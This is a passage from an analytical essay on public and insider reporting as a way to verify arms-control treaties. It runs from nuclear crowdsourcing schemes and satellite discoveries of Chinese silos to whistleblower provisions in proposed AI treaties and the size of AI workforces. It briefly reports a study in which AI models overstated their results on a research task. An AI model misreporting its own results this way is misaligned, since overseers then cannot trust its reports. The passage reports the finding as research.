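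This would remove the conflict of loyalties, because people would be doing what their government had asked, but it would also let the government influence the result. A state that hid missiles in a cave could invite everyone to search the woods without risking their discovery. Gottemoeller acknowledged that underground sites were a problem and that governments might manipulate such challenges.

She also suggested using the accelerometers in phones and tablets, the small sensors that detect which way up the device is. A single tablet that shakes has probably been bumped, but if hundreds shake at almost the same moment, there may have been an earthquake or an explosion, and the exact times show roughly where. Google later built a network of this kind from Android phones to give earthquake warnings, so the principle is sound. But a state can test a bomb in a desert where there are few phones,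 and seismic stations already monitor the world for nuclear tests.

Radiation sensors have a similar limitation. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, volunteers for a project called Safecast gathered more than four million radiation readings, but they were measuring contamination spread over a wide area. A detector picks up a warhead only from within about 100 metres, so a volunteer would have to walk right past the place where it was stored.

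Bansak was more hopeful. He thought phones and social media could combine physical and non-physical inspection. Someone who photographs an odd convoy, for example, supplies a physical record as well as a witness's account.

In August 2012 the State Department opened a public contest on the question "How Can the Crowd Support Arms Control Transparency Efforts?" Gottemoeller announced it in *Mobilizing American Ingenuity To Strengthen National Security*. CivSource reported the results in *State Department holds Google Hangout, talks arms control* (2013). The $5,000 first prize went to Bombshelltoe, a website by the graduate student Lovely Umayam that used culture to explain nuclear issues. One runner-up designed an app that rewarded people for sharing information about arms agreements, and said he did not want to create "a social network of pseudo spies". The other designed a game in which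 experts would set tasks and citizens would complete them with photographs and reports from their phones.

The best entry in the contest on using the crowd to monitor treaties was a way of educating the crowd. That may have been sensible, since people can't report a violation they don't understand, but it didn't answer the question of how they could help monitor treaties. In the next contest, in 2013, the State Department turned from the public back to the inspectors. Its *Announcement of the 2013 Innovation in Arms Control Challenge* (2013) asked for information technology to support inspections, and Nextgov's *Is There an App for Arms Control?* (2013) put the rewards at $10,000. No arms treaty is known to have adopted any of the entries.

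### The 2014 redefinition

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published the fullest account of this approach in 2014, after a two-year project with American, British, Norwegian and Swedish officials. It redefined societal verification as the use of information from individuals or expert communities by states or international organisations to verify a treaty. Citizens had a duty to report in Rotblat's version, but under this definition they mostly produce data and governments decide what to do with it.

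The organisation considered the name "inspection by the people" and rejected it. It argued that Melman's and Bohn's idea depended almost entirely on whistleblowing and took no account of the enormous amount of information the public now produces for other reasons. It also thought the old name obscured the fact that governments make the final judgement about compliance.

Its four models cover observation and mobilisation, each with and without the monitored government's agreement.

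| Model | Government agrees? | What the public does | Example | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National observation | No | Nothing new | Noticing unusual gatherings of technical experts | Soon |
| National mobilisation | No | Looks for violations at outsiders' request | Spotting vehicles that carry nuclear weapons | Where outsiders can reach the public |
| Cooperative observation | Yes | Nothing new | Detecting a nuclear test in routine environmental data | When treaty parties accept it |
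| Cooperative mobilisation | Yes | Looks for violations at its government's request | Watching for new buildings at nuclear sites | Probably only in the long term |

National mobilisation is the riskiest for citizens, because outsiders encourage them to act and their own government may treat them as spies. Cooperative mobilisation is safer, but the organisation recognised that states which trust each other enough to accept it may not want such strict checks.

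The report is also inconsistent about insiders. It leaves whistleblowing out of the definition but still seems to rely on it. It argues that any legal protection for citizen reporters would have to exclude people who reveal classified information, because governments would not accept anything else. In a secret weapons programme, that would exclude nearly everyone with direct knowledge. Yet the report also says that cooperative mobilisation would need legally protected ways for professional insiders to report, and that these could expose activities with few outward signs.

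### Privacy, hoaxes and Chinese politics

Using data that people have already published can still harm them, because many don't realise what it reveals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the example of the American retailer Target, which worked out from shopping habits which customers were pregnant. A father complained about the advertisements his daughter was receiving, then learned that she was expecting a baby. An analyst could combine equally ordinary details to work out where a weapons engineer had moved. In the early 2000s, public anger over a DARPA project to search personal data for signs of terrorism had led Congress to close the office responsible.

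Companies control most of the data, so a business decision could cut off a source that a treaty relied on. In 2012 Twitter tightened its rules for outside programmers, and the developers of a free tool popular with academics said the change had made the tool useless for all but the smallest networks. Twitter ended most free access to its data in 2023.

The organisation expected analysts to detect all but extremely sophisticated deception, partly by relying on trusted moderators, as Wikipedia does. But it also pointed out that internet users had wrongly identified several people as suspects after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, an error that required no forgery.

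China was the organisation's main example of political resistance. Chinese leaders held that trust between states had to start at the top, and they worried about anything that might turn citizens against the government. Dissidents had sometimes invented or exaggerated scandals online, which gave officials a reason to distrust public reports. The organisation concluded that mobilising the Chinese public might be unrealistic and could damage relations between governments, but it thought Chinese experts might still be willing to check foreigners' conclusions.

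Citizens, as well as governments, may resist societal verification. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of India argues that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination, and that it may be irresponsible to encourage citizens of some countries to take part. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim of Egypt adds that many people in the Middle East resent Israel's nuclear monopoly, and wonders whether campaigns for public monitoring could lead some of them to conceal information. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim of Malaysia suggests starting with people whose own interests are at stake. After investigators looked into a Malaysian firm's alleged role in making centrifuge parts for Libya, Malaysia passed a strict export law in 2010, and engineers there now have a professional reason to notice suspicious orders.

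### Three thousand warheads and three hundred silos

In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied the tunnels where China keeps missiles. Drawing partly on Chinese material from the internet, the team suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when the usual outside estimate was about 240. Critics traced the higher number to unsourced online writing from the 1990s. Outside estimates are still around 600, even after years of rapid growth in China's arsenal.

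The Nuclear Threat Initiative took this as a warning against studying Chinese social media without someone who knows the language and culture well enough to check the results. A search engine might also return a hundred websites that all repeat a number from one anonymous post, which is still only one source. Even an accurate account of the tunnels would not have shown how many warheads were inside.

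Outsiders did much better in 2021. In June, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California announced that they had used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and a third was reported in August. The Pentagon later counted at least 300 silos in the three fields.

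The silos suited this method because they were large and stood in a regular grid in open desert. Dome-shaped covers over many of the construction sites also made them easier to recognise. Anyone who doubted the finding could buy another picture of the same place. But the analysts couldn't see which silos held missiles. The Pentagon judged in late 2025 that more than 100 probably did, using intelligence that the public doesn't have.

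The analysts had shown that private citizens could discover a major military project that its government had not announced, which in the 1950s would have required a spy plane or an informant. They had not caught a violation, because no treaty limited China's silos. Three hundred silos in a desert are also easier to find than a few hidden warheads. Satellite analysts do best with the large, visible programmes that Portnoy thought governments could already see from above.

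### Whose weapons the public watches

Eveleth, Lewis, Korda and Kristensen all worked in the United States and were studying an American rival. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, which Sara Al-Sayed wrote with Glaser and Mian after a workshop at Princeton in spring 2023, argues that this pattern is typical. Most of the skills, money and media attention are in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe, and analysts there tend to examine countries that already worry their own governments. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian call this habit a "selective gaze", a phrase they borrow from other scholars.

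They describe a cycle in which a government names a country as a threat, and analysts buy satellite pictures of it and publish what looks suspicious. News reports then lead to calls for an investigation, which raises new questions and prompts the analysts to buy more pictures. Secrecy itself is treated as evidence of guilt. The satellite companies reinforce the pattern, because they vet their customers, and governments are often the largest buyers of their images.

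Selective watching distorts comparisons between countries, even when the sites it finds are real, as the Chinese silos certainly are. Suppose two countries each have one secret site, and each analyst who studies a country has a 20 per cent chance of finding its site. If ten analysts independently study the first country and one studies the second, the chance of discovery is 89 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. Newspaper readers would probably conclude that only the first country had a secret site.

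This is a serious objection to using such work in a treaty, since governments that expect to be watched more closely than their rivals have little reason to accept it. The distortion is smaller where a government publishes a lot of information itself, as the United States does about its nuclear forces, and the Federation of American Scientists also tracks the American arsenal. More fundamentally, the Princeton researchers think public monitoring may increase distrust between countries if it lacks the purpose Rotblat intended, which was for citizens to hold their own governments to account.

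Their remedies include bringing in people who live near uranium mines, weapons plants and waste sites, and holding regional conferences outside the usual centres. They point to Brazil, which has signed the nuclear ban treaty and gives away images from its civilian satellites. More analysts in more countries would help, but free images intended for farming and disaster relief are often too coarse to show activity at a military site.

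### Faked pictures

In 2009 a hoaxer had to alter a photograph by hand, which left an original that the MIT team could find. Image generators now produce a new picture in seconds, without altering an existing one. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found AI-generated videos of supposed attacks and reported that the three most popular fakes had drawn more than 100 million views in total.

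Several of the MIT team's checks would now be much weaker. A language model can describe one false location in twenty different ways, so hoaxers no longer need to repeat themselves. The unannounced banner would still work, because a forger can't copy a detail without knowing about it. Inspectors could likewise keep some features of declared sites secret, but they have no such details for a site they have never seen.

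Easy forgery makes the pictures analysts accept less reliable, even if they remain good at spotting fakes. Suppose they receive 100 genuine pictures and 1,000 fakes in a year, accept 90 per cent of the genuine ones and reject 95 per cent of the fakes. They then accept 90 genuine pictures and 50 fakes, so about 64 per cent of the accepted pictures are genuine. If the number of fakes rises to 10,000 and nothing else changes, that share falls to about 15 per cent.

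A government can also dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake, which makes being caught on camera less risky. Software could help sort the growing mass of material, but the Princeton researchers warn that there are too few good examples to train it on and that an adversary could corrupt the data.

Satellite pictures have some protection against forgery because competing companies photograph the same places, and a forger would have to deceive all of them. A worker's photograph from inside a bunker may be the only one in existence, so outside analysts have no second picture to compare it with. An inspectorate with the right to enter the bunker could check whether the photograph was genuine.

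## Insider reporting in proposals for AI treaties, 2023–2026

Researchers who plan treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to reporting by insiders, whom the crowdsourcing schemes mostly left out. Some fear that an AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one until it can be done safely. Others want narrower rules, such as requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Either kind of agreement would need a way to catch a government that cheated.

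### What an employee could recognise

The fullest draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Their agreement would forbid three main things:

- training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the estimated total for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1
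- keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites (16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025)
- research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check

Hidden chips would be the easiest of these to recognise. A technician can count them, but she would also need to know whether the government had declared the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that builders, guards, suppliers and finance staff might also know about a hidden data centre. Fewer people could recognise a forbidden training run at a declared site. The engineers in charge would know its size, but an electrician would see the same machines whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

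Banned research would leave even less visible evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size, so the researchers' colleagues may be the only witnesses. But they would have to judge whether an idea fell under a ban whose scope the treaty's officials could change.

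Reports of illegal training would also have to come quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 12 days, and 100,000 could reach it in under three hours. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A report within a year would be soon enough to expose a hidden missile force, but by then a government could have finished training a model and copied it to other sites. Reports would be more useful against a hidden data centre, because people have to build and supply it before anyone can train a model there.

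### Regular visits to the inspectors

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, classify whistleblowers as a national technical means, because a state can encourage them without the suspected state's consent. The whistleblowers could be employees, contractors or local residents. But the authors concede that a determined government might stop its people from contacting anyone. They suggest regular interviews with staff as a remedy, though these would need that government's cooperation.

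*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as "high" and estimates that they could be ready in less than a year. Its version includes guaranteed asylum and ways to report that withstand intense state surveillance. The rating makes sense in that reporting needs no new technology and governments have used it before. But the survey assumes strong political will, which the earlier schemes lacked, and the rating doesn't show that anyone would come forward. Secure channels may also be harder to provide than the survey implies. Baker and colleagues note that standard tools for private online communication don't protect people whose computers the state has bugged or whom it is watching on camera.

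Baker and colleagues propose having people report in person. The treaty would require each developer to send relevant employees periodically to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long one didn't give an informant away. If 500 employees each went four times a year for half an hour, the interviews would take 1,000 hours, about half of one full-time job. The same schedule at a chip company with 100,000 employees would need about 100 full-time interviewers, so Baker and colleagues would limit visits there to the most relevant staff.

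The visits could also help people recognise violations. An employee could read the parts of her employer's declaration that concerned her own work, on a screen hidden from both the inspectors and the employer's representative. If she had trained a model on 5,000 chips and the declaration listed 500, she would know it was false. The nuclear schemes seldom gave workers a way to check what their government had declared.

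Employees could describe a violation but not hand over the company's models, data or code. The developer could also ask them afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. These safeguards partly address the old complaint that inspection is a cover for spying.

The method is weakest against a project that inspectors don't know about, because the government would not send that project's staff. Melman's trial letters had a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest checking who works where through publications and social media, and they expect employees to expose a false staff list. Employees could do that only if some of those the government sent knew whom it had left out.

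Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing and interviews as two of six "largely independent" layers of checking, any one of which, fully implemented, could verify compliance. They also say it is unclear how well either would work, because that depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. Since both layers rely on the same people, they may well fail together. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If there were a 30 per cent chance that loyalty or fear defeated both at once, and their other failures were independent, that figure would fall to about 64 per cent.

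Bohn's idea of using lie detectors has also come up again. Scher suggests research into better ones, for use on AI researchers and on officials who might know of a secret project. He argues, much as Orlansky did in 1964, that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing the technology because it could be abused.

### The reporting article in the 2025 draft

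Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft protects anyone who in good faith provides credible information about an actual or planned violation. Informants can report anonymously to the coalition's technical body or to any member government. Governments must not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or threaten informants, their families or close associates, or restrict their movements. Contracts that forbid such reports have no force. Member states must also offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit, whereas the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention offered asylum but no help leaving the country.

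The November 2025 draft is much weaker on what happens after an insider reports. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same protections for insiders, but it would have a council of fifteen states decide by majority whether to inspect a suspected site. The November draft requires consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects the two countries' power over AI, but a secret project would also matter most in those countries.

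If the council agrees, the accused state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It has a say in who they are, and it can normally face no more than twenty such inspections a year.

Another clause could endanger informants. Under it, the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Article X separately requires the body to protect informants' identities but doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. Even without her name, a Chinese engineer's description of a hidden data centre might show the Chinese government which of a few dozen people had written it. A safer rule would withhold reports from the accused government until inspectors were ready to visit.

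The same clause would send her report to Washington. That would make the report harder for China to suppress, but the clause has the same problem as Portnoy's filter, which also sent reports to a rival power. The consequences could be more violent here because the draft lets states sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence if other measures fail. An engineer who would accept an inspection of her workplace might not report it if that could lead to a foreign airstrike that kills her colleagues.

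The draft is still only a proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) set out its fifteen articles again in May, and the paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) appeared in conference proceedings in July. The paper's abstract still says that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft's commentary points to an existing law, the European Union's AI Act, which extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. The act is a useful precedent for protecting employees, but it doesn't cover reports that a government has violated an international agreement.

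### Beside the older plans

| | Clark and Sohn, 1958 | Rotblat, 1993 | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Everyone | Everyone, but chiefly scientists and engineers | Anyone who knows of a violation | Officials and staff of developers, data centres and suppliers | Anyone with relevant information |
| Right or duty | Legal duty | Right and civic duty | Voluntary | Voluntary, though visits are routine | Protected right |
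| Channel | UN Inspection Service | Local offices of an international authority | Channels that withstand surveillance | Private visits to inspectors | Technical body or any member government |
| Protection | No penalties; asylum, including for families | National law | Asylum | Anonymity, perhaps asylum | No retaliation; asylum and safe transit, including for families |
| Reward | Yes | Expenses, seldom more | Unspecified | Possible, once inspectors confirm the report | None specified |
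| What happens to a report | UN inspectors receive it | The authority checks the informant's good faith, then investigates | Unspecified | Inspectors look into it | The United States and China see it, and both must agree to an inspection |

The biggest change is that the AI proposals drop the general duty to report and only encourage reporting. Scher and colleagues want national leaders to promote the reporting of hidden chips as "a patriotic or humanitarian duty", which is close to what Szilard proposed in 1961. Scher adds that leaders should call secret AI work a serious offence even if a superior ordered it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

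Dropping the duty to report is probably right for AI. A law that made everyone look for warheads would have been a burden, but people would at least have been looking for a physical object. The 2025 draft forbids states to let people teach or publish prohibited research, so under a general duty to report, a student might have to report a lecturer for explaining an idea, which would be much closer to the Stasi's use of informers than anything Melman proposed.

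Scher does suggest a narrower obligation, under which five or more employees from different divisions of a high-risk organisation would regularly sign a statement that it was doing no banned research and planned none. He compares this to an American law under which company executives must certify their accounts and can be prosecuted for lying. Signing would make it harder for senior staff to remain ignorant of their colleagues' work. Scher admits that it would not stop a highly competent adversary, and a government that ordered the violation would be unlikely to prosecute the people who covered it up.

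The proposals differ on whether to pay whistleblowers. Scher's model is the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government that hides a data centre is unlikely to pay a fine, so a treaty body would need its own fund for rewards, as it would have under the Clark–Sohn plan. The 2025 draft leaves payments out of its reporting article, and its commentary says that they might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

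Beri and Baker studied a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and judged that at least 87 per cent had acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, although rewards were rarely available. These findings give some support to Rotblat's preference for moral motives. But the sample is small, mostly American and made up of well-known people whose reports succeeded, and such people may be unusually principled or unusually good at explaining themselves.

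But the same study found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, mostly in a country with laws and courts that can restrain employers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, which in a secret state project would warn the people responsible. Routine visits to inspectors might help by giving employees someone else to tell first.

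The AI proposals deal better with intercepted messages and unrecognised violations than Melman or Rotblat did. They deal less fully with a government that breaks its promise to protect informants. Under the 2025 draft, mistreating an informant is itself a violation, and the council can call for sanctions, but the accused government may sit on that council. The proposals also do not solve the problem of violations carried out by a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether any incentive would overcome a major government effort to divide up the work and choose loyal people.

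Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility, which earlier writers did not have to consider, that AI systems will do much of the engineering. They suggest requiring developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could have that behaviour removed, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

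## Does a concentrated AI workforce make reporting more reliable?

Melman expected a secret missile programme to need tens of thousands of workers, but a secret AI project might need only a few hundred. They would, however, come from a small profession whose members mostly work for a few companies and understand what they are building, and many of them worry about it. Baker and colleagues think that checks relying on these people could provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas states could probably get round the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them. The reliability of reporting therefore depends largely on whether the expertise and worries of AI staff make up for their small numbers.

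### How many people work at the frontier

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces LinkedIn counts for 28 July 2026: 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic. These figures are rough because people write their own profiles and don't always update them when they leave. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), a chart of the company's leadership last updated on 16 July, lists a staff of about 4,500, less than half the LinkedIn figure. That number may have been a few months old, because in March OpenAI was planning to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 during the year (Semafor, *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year*, 2026). OpenAI's true headcount in July was probably between the two.

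Anthropic's count can be roughly checked against its revenue. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the year to September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Those two quarters alone give

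($16.8 billion + $11.6 billion) ÷ $6.6 million ≈ 4,300 employees

The other half of the year would raise the total, so LinkedIn's 5,567 is plausible.

These companies are no longer small. In late 2023 Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. But many of the newer staff sell products or support customers and would know little about how their company trains its models.

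The Chinese figures are older and less complete. Zhipu had 883 employees in June 2025 and MiniMax had 385 that September, according to their prospectuses for share sales in Hong Kong. Press reports in early 2025 put DeepSeek's staff at under 200. Alibaba and ByteDance also train leading models, but their AI teams belong to much larger companies, so total headcounts are a poor guide to the size of those teams.

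Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people could lead a frontier training run or would understand one. Lists of contributors give a rough idea. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model credits about 200 people, including some who labelled data or handled business matters. The number who could lead such a run is presumably smaller, at a guess a few dozen at each company. Even someone who understands a run may not know whether the government has declared it.

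### What the formula gives for a small workforce

The table applies the formula used for Melman's missile workers to smaller groups. As before, *p* is each person's independent chance of reporting a violation.

| People who know | Chance of a report if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a report if *p* is 2 per cent | *p* needed for a 98 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
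| 2,000 | 18% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 33% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 10% | 54% |

A small workforce therefore makes a report less likely, other things being equal. For 200 AI engineers to be as likely to produce a report as 40,000 missile workers, each engineer must be about 200 times as likely to report as each missile worker. Concentration helps only if it raises *p* that much or makes workers easier for inspectors to reach.

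A concentrated workforce probably does make the workers easier to reach. In the earlier example of Rotblat's register, a secret programme's 50 recruits were hard to pick out among 5,000 ordinary job changes. If only 2,000 people could do the work, the same turnover rate would produce just 100 ordinary job changes a year, and the 50 recruits would make up a third of the names. A government could still run the secret project inside a company where these people already worked, but then their colleagues would be more likely to notice something.

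Timing also matters, because *p* in the table is the chance that a person reports before it is too late. If each of 200 people has a 2 per cent chance of reporting over a year, spread evenly, the chance of at least one report in the first month is only about 29 per cent, and a training run might be finished within that month.

### Why AI employees might be unusually willing

An engineer who plans a training run knows roughly how much computing power it will use. In that respect, an AI project's core staff would be more like the senior scientists who exposed the Soviet biological programme than like the Manhattan Project's plant workers.

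AI researchers also change employers often. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a newer developer. Jan Leike led safety work at OpenAI, publicly criticized the company when he resigned in 2024, and joined Anthropic within weeks. People who can easily find another job have less to fear from being fired. Researchers who change jobs also have friends at rival companies who know enough to ask them difficult questions.

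This advantage might not last under a strict treaty. If governments banned frontier training, a researcher who reported a secret project could not simply join a competitor, because the competitors would have stopped the same work.

In November 2023, Reuters reported on an unreleased OpenAI reasoning project, then known internally as Q*, about ten months before the company released a model based on it. OpenAI had tried to restrict knowledge of the work. According to the Financial Times, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. The leak shows that compartmentalisation at an AI company can fail, though the people who talked to reporters risked their jobs rather than a treason charge.

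### The employees' letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. That request is fairly close to Rotblat's protection for citizens. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

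The second letter drew far more support. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Senior executives also signed (Nolan 2026), and by 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026).

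Using the LinkedIn headcounts, Mowshowitz reports that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed soon after publication. If OpenAI had only 4,500 employees, its share was nearly 8 per cent. At least five of the OpenAI signatories were the kind of people who would know about an illegal training run. They gave job titles in pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, in the list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day.

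The signatures are good evidence that many AI employees worry about the technology and want governments to be able to slow it down together. If that request led to a treaty, the employees might well see it as their own, and Portnoy thought this kind of belief mattered more than rewards or penalties. But the signatures are much weaker evidence that anyone would expose a state secret.

Most people risked very little by signing. The letter revealed nothing confidential, broke no law and didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Each person also signed alongside more than a thousand others, whereas someone who reported a secret project would probably act alone, against the wishes of both employer and government. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, didn't give their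 names.

A letter from earlier in 2026 is a slightly better test of their independence. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to replace it. The employees were opposing their own government and possibly their employers' plans, but they did so lawfully and in a large group.

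The July figures allow a rough range of estimates. About 4.2 per cent of the staff at the three companies had signed. If only signatories would report a secret project, and one in ten of them would do so, then *p* is 0.42 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 200 randomly chosen employees would report is 57 per cent. If only one in a hundred signatories would report, the chance falls to 8 per cent.

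But a government wouldn't choose people at random. The letter's website names most of the people who signed, and a security officer could start by excluding them. So people who make their worries public are less likely to learn of a secret they might have reported.

### What would keep them quiet

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are about to become extremely rich, some of them billionaires, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). Szilard's $1 million reward would hardly tempt an engineer who held $10 million in shares of the company she was exposing.

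OpenAI once used its shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the *Right to Warn* letter, refused, though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms, and he kept his shares. Few people would take that risk, but if 200 people know about a violation, a few may be enough to report it.

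Wealth can also make people bolder once they can spend it. Anthropic's shares had no public market when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. After a company goes public, employees can eventually sell their shares, and the company loses much of its financial leverage over those who do.

Prison is a more serious threat. If the American government took over frontier AI work or moved it into a classified programme, staff would need security clearances, and telling foreign inspectors about the project could bring charges under the Espionage Act. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they report to American authorities or to people inside the company. Investigators would also screen staff for divided loyalties, which could exclude many researchers. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38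 per cent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. The remaining staff would probably have fewer friends abroad and trust the government more.

China's government already has more control over its researchers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The political scientist Amy Zegart and her colleague Emerson Johnston traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. Researchers who have never left are less likely to know anyone abroad who could help them, though they may be just as worried about AI.

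Melman's problem with the Soviet Union could therefore return. If 200 people in each country knew of a violation there, and *p* was 2 per cent in the United States and 0.1 per cent in China, the chance of a report would be 98 per cent for the American violation and 18 per cent for the Chinese one. These values of *p* are invented, but American negotiators would probably suspect a difference of this kind, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

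Even an employee who is willing to report a violation may not recognise one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same cluster of chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Better methods can also let a training run within a computing limit produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. An engineer who discovers such a method might break no rule, or might break a research ban without realising it. By contrast, a worker who helps fit a warhead to a missile can hardly mistake the job for commercial work.

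Compartmentalisation would make this harder still. A government could have one team prepare data, another write the training software and a third run the chips, with only a few managers knowing the total. Frontier training is hard to divide this way because engineers constantly check how a run is going and change it. Strict separation might slow the project, as Szilard thought it had slowed the American atomic bomb, or produce a worse model. But a government might accept the delay to avoid exposure.

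### How automation changes the number who know

AI systems are taking over some of the work that now gives people knowledge of a project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their capability by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

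If the doubling continued at that rate, the horizon would reach about 167 hours, or one working month, in roughly nine and a half months, by September 2027. The trend may not hold, and a project involves much more than tasks with checkable answers. But the trend suggests that a secret project could soon do without many of its programmers.

Models have been worse at finding new research ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. For now, a project that needed original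 ideas would still need some good researchers.

The developers want to reduce that need. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build the business around "closing the loop", which means having AI systems improve their successors. He also reads it as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A government that wanted a secret project would therefore not have to develop this automation itself.

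Suppose a project needs 200 people who understand it, each with a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If AI agents replace 180 of them and the remaining 20 are no more willing to talk, the chance that at least one person reports it falls from 98 to 33 per cent. With five people left, it is about 10 per cent. The fall would probably be steeper in practice, because a government that needed only five people could choose the most loyal. It could also use AI to read their messages and watch for signs of doubt, which it could not easily have done for 40,000 missile workers.

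Automation does less to help a government hide a data centre. People still have to build, supply and repair it, and to report it they need to know only whether the government has declared the site, not what its chips are computing. Reports from builders and technicians may therefore remain useful after reports from researchers have become rare.

### Whether AI systems might report

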